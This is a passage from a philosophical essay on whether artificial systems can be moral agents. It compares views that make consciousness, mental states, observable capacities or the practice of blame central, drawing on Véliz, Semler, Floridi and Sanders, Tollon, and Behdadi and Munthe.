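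The claim about deliberation is open to doubt because "conscious" has two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state, from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental processes. Deliberation plainly requires access consciousness, since the broker could not weigh her client's interests against her bonus if what she knew about him never reached her reasoning. It is much less obvious that deliberation also requires phenomenal consciousness, and a machine might make information available throughout its workings without feeling anything.

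Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to exercise it. The second would apply even to a weapon that always picked the right target. A racist might join an army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but fight in a just war and kill only enemy soldiers whom his comrades could also permissibly kill. A sociopath might also obey the laws of war while caring nothing about other people's suffering. Many of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, though neither kills anyone he shouldn't. Purves and colleagues attribute this unease to the men's failure to act for the right reasons, and they think that a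 machine could not act for the right reasons either. They consider this objection serious but not decisive, since machines might make so many fewer mistakes than soldiers that using them would still be right.

This second objection does not depend on the claim that moral agents must be conscious. On one account that Purves and colleagues discuss, to take something as a reason is to have a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act. They deny that machines can have such attitudes, but on this account a machine that did have them could act for reasons even if it felt nothing. They do mention felt experience as a plausible requirement for moral judgment, without claiming outright that it is necessary.

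### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Philosophers invented zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical body. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies the idea to ethics. Its moral zombie gives to charity, stands up for vulnerable people, and also insults and betrays others, but it never feels guilt, compassion or anything else. Véliz concludes that we cannot coherently think of this creature as a moral agent, though we can easily imagine it having these effects on the world, since even a hurricane can do great harm. She argues that moral agency requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. She requires sentience rather than just consciousness because a being might conceivably have experiences without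 ever feeling good or bad.

We can set out her argument as follows.

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. So only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent.
5. Moral zombies and existing algorithms feel neither.
6. So they are not moral agents.

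Véliz grants that she cannot prove step 5 for algorithms, but says she could not prove it for rocks either. To support steps 2 and 3, she describes a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In her view, the person's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to spare the person discomfort and no idea how aching arms feel. Such a machine's values would be at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. She also argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is like.

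Many of Véliz's other examples concern limits that a moral zombie would not have. She points out that the algorithms that find vulnerable applicants for expensive, low-quality colleges never wonder whether the work is wrong and cannot leave for a more ethical job. A self-driving car cannot decide to spend the day in the countryside, and nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. But a moral zombie behaves exactly as we do, so it would resign in protest and change its mind when it heard a good argument. The examples show that the algorithms are inflexible, but they leave open whether a flexible being would also need to feel in order to be a moral agent. The claim about persuasion is also dated. Users now argue with language models, and in *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe agents built on such models that reason about many subjects and revise their plans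 in response to feedback. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar too, however, doubt that these systems have all the capacities that personhood requires.

Véliz is more tentative about the zombie itself. If it is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she tells it that this hurts, Véliz says only that it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to the woman's reason. Someone who thinks that responding to a reason requires feeling will say that it is not, while someone who thinks that the zombie moved because it believed she was in pain and wanted her not to be will say that it is.

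Critics of Véliz also argue that some moral agents feel nothing. People blame armies, universities and companies, and explain these groups' actions by what the groups want and believe. If the broker's firm has a policy of pushing the worthless fund, clients may blame the firm as well as the broker, although the firm has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. If the firm is a moral agent, step 4 is false as it stands. Véliz could answer that the firm gets its values from people who do feel, so group agency depends on sentience. This answer would not apply to an organisation staffed entirely by machines, but the two sides' dispute is about whether such an organisation could be a moral agent.

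### Action and moral concepts without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues against the consciousness requirement that Himma and Véliz defend. She imagines a team of computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, and she thinks they could succeed. She asks what it takes to be a moral agent at all, not whether a moral agent has to be aware of what she is doing on each occasion. Unlike philosophers who loosen the definition of moral agency to include machines, Semler keeps it demanding. Her robot must be able to act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, which she thinks requires four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

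Like Johnson, Semler requires that an action come from mental states, but she argues that these states do not have to be felt. Her example is a traveller who packs her passport for Zurich because she believes, without any accompanying feeling, that Switzerland is a country. The main theories of belief explain it by inner representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience. Similarly, intending to raise an arm may mostly consist of having a plan.

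Desire is a harder case because wanting something often involves a feeling. Semler replies that a teacher can want a whiteboard marker without feeling any longing, and may also not feel her further desire to share what she knows. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain that philosophers who think of desires as dispositions also disagree about whether pleasure is involved. Some say that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, so only a being that feels can have desires. Others say that it is to be disposed to bring the thing about, which doesn't require feeling.

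Semler's examples show that people have beliefs and desires they are not feeling at the time, but not that a being which never felt anything could have them. An opponent can say that the traveller's belief is a real belief partly because she could consciously bring it to mind whenever she liked. Theories that define beliefs and desires by what they do give Semler better support. Anyone who accepts one of these theories has no reason to require feeling as well, so an opponent who still requires it needs a different theory of what beliefs and desires are.

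The second capacity is having moral concepts. A toddler can act, but Semler does not count her as a moral agent, because she lacks concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Many concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, have no particular feel. Pain does, but we also have a third-person concept of it, which we use to think about other people's pain. Semler argues that this concept is enough for a being to know that people want to avoid pain and that causing it is bad.

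Raffaele Rodogno, whose objection Semler discusses at length, compares "morally wrong" with "red". He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people can. But some colours seem calming or cheerful because of how they look, and Rodogno says she cannot grasp these connections. He thinks someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

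Semler answers that the blind woman has the concept of red even if she can't make a few inferences about it. She also doubts that the woman can't make them, since other people can tell the woman that blue calms them, and she can learn how it does so. Semler adds that a zombie would by definition use the word "wrong" just as we do. Rodogno should take this objection seriously, because it relies on his own view that having a concept means being able to use it properly. But the zombie example shows only that we can describe a being that uses moral concepts without feeling. As Semler says, whether anyone could build one is an open question.

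The comparison with colour also has a weakness. People do persuade one another that something is wrong, usually by pointing to a broken promise or an injury that someone had overlooked, but nobody can argue a blind woman into seeing red. Rodogno could reply that such moral arguments eventually rest on which emotions a situation merits. Even if he is right, a being might learn to judge correctly when guilt or anger is merited without ever feeling either.

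### Feeling the pull of a reason

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons, her third capacity, into three parts. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the quick route, and let it govern what he does. The third part means that he takes the longer route because of the bystander and would have taken the quick one if nobody had been in the way.

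Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can "feel the pull" of that reason. Semler accepts that feelings often help people to notice what matters and to act quickly. But people also make moral decisions coolly, and sometimes do the right thing against their feelings. Semler thinks that if we discovered someone had made a long series of flexible and sensible moral decisions without any feelings affecting them, we would not call that person unresponsive to reasons. She also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines might behave more ethically in war than soldiers, because fear and frustration would not distort the machines' decisions.

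Arkin's point will not persuade Purves and colleagues, since the racist and the sociopath in their examples also behave correctly. To answer them, Semler needs an account of acting for the right reason. On her account, an agent that helps a stranger acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire. This separates her agent from the racist, who wants to kill people he hates, and from the sociopath, who does not care whether what he does is right. She answers the other objection, that moral judgment does not reduce to rules, by saying that her agent need not follow a rulebook. If rules cannot capture morality, that is a problem for programming machines with rules, whether or not the machines are conscious.

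Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend a related answer in asking whether an AI system without sentience could be a person in John Rawls's political sense. One of Rawls's conditions is a capacity to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. In their reading, this condition is meant to distinguish committed citizens from those who obey only while it suits them, and the difference lies in how each would act if circumstances changed. Training could make a machine's commitment firm in this sense without giving it feelings. They also mention filters that block a system's proposed actions when those actions break the rules. Such a filter might make the trading program reliably honest, but the clients' interests would still play no part in its choices. Reliability may be enough for a stable society, but moral credit seems to require that the agent act because of what makes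 the act right.

A being might recognise moral reasons and still lack any motive to act on them. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act without some passion. When we imagine injuring someone, she says, we may flinch as we remember what physical pain is like. Semler first replies that people do not always act for the sake of their own feelings. This is true, but it does not answer Véliz, because a person who acts from compassion may aim entirely at someone else's good and still need the feeling to move them.

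Semler's better reply is that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off and act on that desire. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Modern followers of Hume often define a desire as a state that combines with belief to produce action, whether or not it is felt. On that definition, Hume's theory of motivation does not require sentience. Véliz therefore also needs the claim that desires, or at least the ones that matter morally, are feelings.

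### Understanding why an act is wrong

A clerk with a perfect moral rulebook might give every consideration its proper weight without seeing why any of it mattered. Semler therefore requires a fourth capacity, moral understanding, and she uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities involved in understanding why something is so. Applied to the broker's sale of the worthless fund, they are:

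- following someone else's explanation of why the sale was wrong
- explaining in one's own words why it was wrong
- concluding that it was wrong from the facts that made it so, such as that she deceived a client who trusted her
- reaching the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a doctor who prescribes a useless drug to earn a commission
- giving the right explanation when told that the sale was wrong
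- giving the right explanation when told that what the doctor did was wrong

Semler says all six are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new cases, and that none of them requires conscious experience. But Véliz thinks nobody can understand morality without having felt something good or bad. She does not think we need to have felt everything. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have some idea of what pain is like.

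Semler doubts that this limited experience provides moral understanding. Ordinary sadness does not tell a person what depression is like, and a depressed friend may reasonably object to someone who claims that it does. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. We can also see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we cannot imagine how the octopus feels. Semler asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough, and why a little first-hand pain would help a being understand the rest of morality.

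But everyone in her examples has felt something, and she admits that her claim about beings with no experience is partly speculative. Her opponents can also answer the first of her questions. Pain is bad largely because of how it feels. A being that had never felt anything could say "because it hurts" when asked why an act was wrong, but it might not see why that was a good explanation. It would then satisfy Hills's list only verbally.

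This answer works best for wrongs that consist mainly in causing suffering. The broker also wronged her client by lying to him and ruining his retirement plans, and a being could understand both wrongs without knowing how disappointment feels. So the argument may show only that a being without feelings would understand some wrongs less fully than we do. Semler accepts this possibility but thinks such a being could still understand enough to be a moral agent. She notes that even Paulina Sliwa, who gives emotional experience an important role in moral understanding, treats it as one of several ways to acquire that understanding.

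### Psychopathy, autism and empathy

Some philosophers have looked for evidence about whether moral agency requires feeling in people with unusual kinds of empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. According to Semler's summary, psychopaths have high cognitive and low affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Aaltola takes this contrast as evidence that moral agency requires affective empathy. Jeanette Kennett had earlier argued that moral agency does not require empathy, on the grounds that autistic people lack it but still deliberate and make moral judgments. Kennett and Aaltola cannot both be right about autism if they mean the same thing by empathy. Autistic people also differ so much from one another that any general description is risky.

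Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Psychopaths can be clever and can report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no remorse and do not treat moral reasons as reasons. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, she does not count them as full moral agents. Psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so sentience is not enough either, but Véliz claims only that it is necessary. She also cites evidence that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be, and suggests that they may be less sentient than other people. This correlation does not establish that feeling less makes people callous, let alone that a being without feelings could not want others to be well off.

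Psychopaths are also difficult evidence because they differ from other people in several ways at once. Semler suggests that they may understand morality but disregard it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be their poor control over their conduct rather than their lack of empathy. To test how much affective empathy matters, we would need people who lacked it but had none of the psychopath's other problems.

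Autistic people provide clearer evidence for a narrower claim, that moral agency does not require an easy grasp of other people's minds. An autistic woman may find it hard to read faces or guess what others are thinking, and may need someone to tell her that a friend is upset, yet be scrupulously fair once she knows the facts. But she has feelings of her own, so her case cannot show that a being without feelings could be a moral agent. Semler accepts that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so neither side has such a being to examine.

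### Mental states without feeling

Semler does not expect to convince philosophers who, like Strawson, base responsibility on emotions. They may think the practice of blame has no point when its target feels nothing. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she also argues that nonconscious agents would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community, even if they were moral agents. We might accept that a robot judge could act for moral reasons and still want a judge who knows what losing one's freedom is like. If only conscious beings can be wronged, nobody could wrong such a robot, although it could wrong others.

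Semler's position shows that the mental-state view need not require consciousness. The objection that nobody can tell whether a machine feels anything therefore applies to Himma and Véliz but not to Semler. Against her, critics would have to argue that nobody can tell whether a machine has beliefs and desires, which is harder if such states are defined by what they do. Refuting the consciousness requirement would also leave Johnson's objections about mental states and freedom unanswered.

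The parity premise also applies differently to the two requirements. Adult humans feel pleasure and pain, so a consciousness test does not exclude them. A critic has to argue instead that people cannot show they pass it. Moral zombies lend some support to this argument, because a zombie would behave just as a person does. Semler's conditions do not exclude machines as a class, although she argues in her thesis that existing systems lack the mental states the conditions require. If Semler is right, Tollon could have kept the demand for internal mental states and given up only the consciousness he reads into it.

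## The view that observable capacities are enough

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality". On their view, we can decide whether a program is a moral agent by watching what it does, without settling whether it believes or feels anything. Floridi returned to the account in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), where he complains that ethics has become lopsided. He says environmental thinkers have argued that we can wrong animals and other parts of nature, but most philosophers still assume that only humans, or groups of humans, can do wrong.

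### Levels of abstraction

Floridi imagines overhearing three people talk about an object. A collector says it has had one owner and has an anti-theft device. A mechanic says the engine is not the original. An economist says it keeps its value but spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be an aeroplane. They don't contradict one another, because each describes different features.

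Floridi and Sanders call such a selection of features a level of abstraction, and define it as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a specified range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the object it stands for. A level is higher, or more abstract, when it leaves more out. A buyer who cared about everything the collector and the mechanic mentioned would be working at a lower level than either.

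On this account, people must specify which observables they are using before they can say whether something is an agent. Floridi denies that this makes the answer arbitrary, because some sets of observables are more informative than others or suit a purpose better. He compares this approach to Alan Turing's. Turing chose typed conversation as the evidence and asked how a machine would have to perform in it to count as intelligent, without defining intelligence itself.

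Floridi and Sanders take the adult human as their clear case and look for a level at which a human still counts as an agent but an earthquake does not. It isn't enough to observe that something has effects on its surroundings, since earthquakes do too. They therefore add three criteria:

1. Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: it can change its own state without a direct stimulus from outside.
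3. Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

Floridi illustrates these criteria by asking what a video camera would record in about thirty seconds. A rock fails all three. Weather would wear it down over centuries, which would count as interaction, but the camera would not show this. An adult passes. She interacts when she answers a colleague's question, and she shows autonomy when she gets up to make coffee without being prompted. For adaptability, Tollon points to people's ability to learn new habits and change their preferences. Thirty seconds of film would rarely show that, though it might show her burning her hand on the kettle and using a cloth the next time.

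Tollon's third case is an email filter. It is interactive because it receives messages and sorts them. Tollon calls it autonomous because it sorts them without the user's help, and adaptive because it learns which messages the user wants. But a camera pointed at a computer for thirty seconds would show hardly any of this. Floridi discusses such a filter at a different level, where an observer sees all the mail that goes in and comes out but not the algorithm that sorts it. Floridi chose the camera to keep a set of examples simple, but Tollon treats it as the proposed level for judging moral agency. In one footnote Tollon says he is only reporting this level and that it may be unsuitable, and in the next he defends it as correct.

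### Good and evil by a threshold

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform an action that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi describes two agents, H and W, one of which is a human and the other a machine. Both respond to a hospital patient's condition, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. An observer who sees only how interactive, autonomous and adaptive they are cannot tell which is the human, and Floridi concludes that the observer should count both as moral agents.

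Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil agents mathematically. A threshold function, *f*, takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance, *t*. An agent is good if *f* never exceeds *t*, and evil if one of its actions takes *f* above *t*. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 2 per cent, a filter that misfiles 1.5 per cent of messages is good and one that misfiles 3 per cent is evil. For a machine that controls the heating on a hospital ward, *f* could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Floridi doubts that we can measure everything relevant in the human case, where he thinks thresholds depend largely on consensus.

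People set the tolerance by ethical judgment, as Floridi says, and the mathematics does not determine what is good. They could assess a pressure valve in the same way. The threshold can also give the same result for very different people. A broker who sells a worthless fund because a colleague showed her forged accounts may exceed the tolerance by as much as one who lies to her client. Floridi and Sanders would not deny that the brokers differ, but they think the difference belongs to a separate question.

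### Sources of evil that nobody blames

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine, but they deny that this prevents it from being a moral agent. They distinguish identifying the source of a good or evil act from judging whether that source is responsible and deserves praise or blame. An agent's intentions matter only to the judgment of responsibility. They think that insisting every moral agent must be open to blame assumes that the only ethical question about conduct is who is responsible for it.

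Floridi gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person. The search is a game to the dog, and nobody thinks it morally responsible for the rescue, but Floridi says we rightly identify it as a source of good. He also mentions Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. Oedipus was the source of these evils without being responsible for them.

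In Strawson's terms, Oedipus has an excuse and not an exemption, since he did not know who his parents were. His case shows that a moral agent can lack responsibility for a particular act, but Floridi needs to show that something could be a moral agent without ever being responsible for anything. The dog is a better example of that, but someone who thinks that moral agents must be open to blame will deny that the dog is a moral agent.

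Their distinction has a practical use. If a program harms people, we can identify it as the source and act on it without first finding someone to blame. Floridi suggests that we could monitor and repair it, cut it off from other systems or delete it, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file. He compares this to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, which nobody regards as punishing the river. But we don't call the river a moral agent either, so if the program is one, it must be because it satisfies the three criteria.

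Floridi and Sanders had already argued in *Artificial Evil* that harms from software fit badly into the traditional categories. They note that philosophers usually divide evil into moral evil, which humans cause, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They argue that autonomous software has produced a new, hybrid class. This is a reason to add a category of harm, but we could do so without calling the software a moral agent.

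### Tollon's changes

Tollon keeps the criteria of interactivity and adaptability but renames autonomy "independence". He thinks the word "autonomy" raises disputes about free will and makes people more likely to infer responsibility from the mere absence of an operator. If someone programs a drone with the wrong location and it flies there by itself and kills civilians, the drone is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the mistake was human and nobody would hold the drone responsible. This is a good reason to avoid the word, but it is not an objection to Floridi and Sanders's criterion, since they deny that autonomy implies responsibility.

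Tollon presents the change as one of terminology, but it also alters the criterion. He uses "independence" to mean operating outside human control, whereas Floridi and Sanders mean changing state without a direct stimulus from the surroundings. A simple thermostat in an empty building may run for months without human control, but it only reacts to the temperature, so it is not autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Tollon counts the email filter as autonomous even though each message it sorts is a stimulus. Behdadi and Munthe also prefer "independence" but keep the original meaning, defining it as an ability to change without immediate external influence.

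Tollon's version has the advantage that independence from humans comes in degrees. He cites Alterman, who points out that engineers repeatedly take a system out of use, correct it and restart it, so much of the credit for its intelligence belongs to its developers. One version of a trading program, for example, may make more of its decisions without supervision than another.

Tollon then describes two positions on responsibility for someone who accepts machines as moral agents. On the conservative option, machines can be the source of moral outcomes but cannot be responsible for them, because responsibility requires psychological states. On the progressive option, a machine could in principle be responsible in the same way as a human, and mental states are no more relevant to evaluating an agent than to identifying one. Floridi and Sanders take the conservative option. Tollon prefers the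 progressive one, partly because he thinks it would help with harms for which no human is responsible.

### Functionalism about the mind

Tollon introduces his account by describing functionalism about the mind, which Behdadi and Munthe note is a different theory. Functionalists about the mind believe in mental states and define them by their causal role. For example, they define the belief that it is raining as a state that typically results from seeing or hearing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. On their theory, anything with a state that plays this role has the belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

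The functional view of moral agency requires no mental states, however we define them, so a philosopher who thinks that minds are immaterial could accept it. A functionalist about the mind could reject it, agree with Johnson that moral acts must come from beliefs and intentions, and argue that some machines could have such states. Powers and Semler take a position closer to this kind of functionalist's.

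The two theories can also have different implications for the same machine. A device that stored a reply to every possible conversation and looked up the right one each time would converse as well as a person, so it would pass any test based only on what it said. A functionalist about the mind could still deny that it had beliefs, because nothing inside it would play the part that beliefs play in producing a person's replies.

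### Whether the view lets in too much

An email filter appears to qualify as a moral agent, though few people would call it one. It meets the three criteria at the level Floridi uses, and it can do harm, for example by hiding a hospital letter so that a patient misses an operation. There are other ways to acknowledge that artefacts matter morally. Johnson calls them moral entities, and Brey (2014) calls them moral factors, meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. With either term, we can discuss the filter's part in the missed operation without classing the filter as a moral agent like the patient's surgeon.

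Floridi can reply that his definition still excludes most things, which he says are not agents at any level of abstraction. His example is the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. The definition is therefore less permissive than it first seems. He also thinks its breadth is useful because it covers companies and other organisations whose conduct does not reduce to one person's decisions. But neither point is a reason to prefer "moral agent" to Brey's term for something as simple as a filter.

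The functional view is more defensible if it requires more sophisticated capacities. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn reserves the term "artificial moral agent" for systems that can pick out what matters morally in a situation and let it influence what they decide and do. A filter that looks only for signs of junk mail would not qualify, even if its mistakes were sometimes disastrous. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets a higher standard for saying that an AI system has its own ethics. The system must work out its own moral principles, intend to do what they require and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu defines these capacities by what the system can do and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility also requires consciousness.

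A stricter test of this kind answers the objection about the filter, but it is hard to apply without again considering how the behaviour is produced. Lu argues that current language models cannot reason morally because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word and cannot derive the principles they ought to follow. The first reason concerns how the models work, which is irrelevant to a functional test. For such a test, researchers would have to check whether the models can derive principles and apply them consistently to new cases, by whatever means.

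### Who chooses the level

Floridi's example of a machine that learns noughts and crosses shows how much depends on the choice of level. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built it from matchboxes and coloured beads. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and each bead in a box stands for a possible move. To play, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made. After a draw he doubles the beads for those moves, and after a win he quadruples them. Over many games the machine stops losing.

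Floridi accepts three verdicts on whether the machine is an agent, each at a different level of observation. An observer who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level the machine is not an agent. Over a tournament the observer sees it improve, and at that level it is an agent. An observer who can also see inside the boxes finds a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level the machine is again not an agent, because what looked like a change in its rules was only a change in its contents.

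By the same reasoning, the trading program could be an agent for a customer who sees only its trades but not for an engineer who can read its code. If the firm published the code, the program would stop being an agent for everyone who studied it, although it would go on making the same trades. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf make a similar objection in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008). They distinguish the user's level from the designer's and consider a program whose controlling table cannot be modified by anyone or by the program itself. At the designer's level, this program clearly differs from a human. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they add that the designer remains responsible even for a program that has changed beyond recognition, because the designer's constraints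 influenced how it changed.

The best reply is that humans might do no better under the same inspection. A neuroscientist who could follow every change in the broker's brain might find that her learning was also a change in its contents under fixed physical laws. It would be unfair to examine the machine's inner workings and not the broker's, so we should judge both at the level at which people ordinarily deal with one another, where both can learn.

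This reply gives the parity premise some support, since it shows that an internal mechanism alone does not disqualify a machine. It does not show that the three criteria include everything relevant. Floridi says that the right level must count adult humans as moral agents, but a level that includes beliefs and intentions does so too. The comparison between H and W does not help him choose between these levels. Two apples may look alike in a black-and-white photograph even though only one is red. Floridi justifies leaving out mental states mainly on the grounds that they are difficult to observe, so his choice of level depends on the argument from other minds.

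### Agency without blame

Floridi and Sanders count adult humans as moral agents, as the preservation requirement demands, because humans can clearly cause good and evil. But the broker's client does not resent her merely for causing his loss. He would not resent a broker who had caused it only because someone jogged her arm. Holding people responsible presupposes that they are accountable, and meeting the three criteria does not establish that anyone is. An account that called humans moral agents only because they met these criteria would satisfy the wording of the requirement but not its purpose.

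Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never meant to replace accountability. They say that a responsible agent must be a source of good or evil and also have the right intentional states. Humans normally have such states, so people can go on blaming one another.

The reply preserves the practice only by bringing back mental states, which Floridi and Sanders rejected as a condition of moral agency partly because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. If that is a good reason, it should also count against requiring mental states for responsibility, and our blame of brokers may then be unjustified. But if people can judge one another's intentions well enough to blame fairly, Johnson can rely on the same judgments when she makes intentions a condition of moral agency.

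Tollon's progressive option avoids this difficulty by dropping mental states as a requirement for responsibility as well. He argues that we hold psychopaths responsible and imprison them even though blame may not matter to them and punishment may not improve them. A machine might likewise be responsible without feeling bad about what it had done, and we might punish it by switching it off or reprogramming it. Tollon admits that some philosophers deny that psychopaths are responsible, and he assumes only that there is a plausible case that they are.

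However, he defends imprisoning psychopaths as a quarantine that protects other people. We also quarantine people with dangerous infections, without blaming them for being ill. Protecting the public from someone is compatible with what Strawson calls the objective attitude, so doing so does not by itself hold that person responsible. Likewise, switching off the trading program does not by itself hold the program responsible.

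To make the progressive option convincing, its defenders would have to describe observable capacities that distinguish an agent we can hold to account from one we can only control. The three criteria are not enough, because the email filter meets them. More promising candidates would be the abilities to understand a complaint, give an honest explanation and treat customers differently because the complaint was justified. We would still have no proof that a trading program with these abilities had an inner life, but its client would have some reason to complain to the program as well as to the firm.

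## The view that the practice of holding responsible comes first

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far artificial entities should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming others and sharing responsibility for a task. This question would replace the question of which conditions make something a moral agent. We can call this the practice-first view. On this view, whether the client who lost his savings to the trading program should complain to it depends on whether it would be right or useful for customers to complain to programs as well as to firms. He need not first find out whether the program has beliefs.

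### Behdadi and Munthe's diagnosis

Behdadi and Munthe blame the confusion they find in the debate partly on the number of concepts in use. Michael and Susan Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, say that a machine could do the morally correct thing and cite an acceptable principle for it without being morally responsible. Mark Coeckelbergh and Bernd Stahl allow that people might hold a machine responsible even though it is not a moral agent. Other philosophers have proposed degrees of agency, or coined terms such as "surrogate agency".

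Behdadi and Munthe also think the debate has overemphasized phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers mostly require it because they think rationality, moral competence or responsibility depends on it. Behdadi and Munthe argue that we could understand each of these as a disposition, a tendency to respond in certain ways to certain situations, although they allow that some kinds of moral competence may need more.

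Behdadi and Munthe mainly object that the dispute between the mental-state view and the functional view gives little practical guidance to hospitals, armies and public authorities, which already have to decide what to let machines do. They want these institutions to weigh the value of a machine's task, the harm it might do, and the social effects of letting it share responsibility with humans. The answer can fall between full responsibility and none. John Sullins has compared robots to working dogs, which people train for specific tasks. For very advanced machines that learn, Behdadi and Munthe prefer a comparison with children, whom adults treat as more responsible as they grow up.

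Behdadi and Munthe say that we could discuss all this without using the term "moral agent". That would avoid some confusion, but we would soon face the old questions about capacities again. We can't tell whether complaining to the trading program would do any good until we know whether it can understand a complaint and act on it. Behdadi and Munthe accept this, and expect the features that philosophers have proposed as conditions of agency to come up again as considerations for or against including a machine in a practice. The change of approach still matters, because a feature can be relevant to one practice and not to another. For example, a program that cannot feel guilt may be a poor candidate for forgiveness and still be able to explain what it did.

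Behdadi and Munthe also argue from precaution that, if we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, it is better to include it by mistake than to exclude a real agent. Wrongly excluding a human clearly harms her, since other people will manage her instead of listening to her. It is less clear what a machine would lose by being excluded, particularly one that felt nothing. Including a machine by mistake can also do harm, since a firm could blame its program to protect itself. Precaution therefore doesn't clearly favour inclusion.

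### Blame as a way of building moral agents

To decide who belongs in the practice of blame, we need to know what the practice is for. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that praise and blame are useful because they influence what people do. But hitting a dog with a rolled-up newspaper also influences what it does, so recent theorists specify more precisely which kind of influence matters. Manuel Vargas argues in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that our practices of praise and blame are justified, taken as a whole, because they help us to recognise moral considerations and act on them. McGeer describes blame as scaffolding. When we blame someone, we treat her as able to see why what she did was wrong, and this expectation prompts her to use that ability, which strengthens it.

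A trainee broker who forgets to tell a client about a fee might see it as a paperwork slip. When the client angrily tells her that he had budgeted for his daughter's wedding to the last pound, she learns what the fee meant to him. She may think of him the next time she fills in the form, and after a few years she may not need anyone to remind her.

Young children are the clearest example of people we hold responsible partly so that they become responsible. When parents tell off an eight-year-old for lying about a broken window, they know she doesn't yet fully understand why honesty matters. They explain why the lie was wrong and hope she will later see for herself why she shouldn't cheat at cards or read her sister's diary. Training a puppy to stay off the sofa is different, because nobody expects the puppy to work out what else it should leave alone.

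The example also shows that capacities still matter in cultivation theories. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, if social value justifies holding something responsible, we should blame infants whenever it would be useful. Vargas and McGeer can answer that blaming a baby would not make it more sensitive to moral reasons. A child need not have the full ability yet, but she must be able to acquire it, and blame must help her do so.

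Blame would have no effect on a trading program that always follows the same fixed rule. A program that learned from its clients' complaints would be a better candidate for blame, but only if it learned to take their interests into account rather than, say, to sell to people who never complain.

### Gogoshin's case for responsible robots

Vargas and McGeer think that blame can make people more responsive to moral reasons. Gogoshin (2021) gives a less optimistic account of what blame achieves in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, and concludes from it that some robots could be responsible. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents him for it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even without the resentment, and the man knew about the promise all along. According to Gogoshin, the resentment adds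 a sting, and next time the man may keep his promise to avoid the sting and not because he promised.

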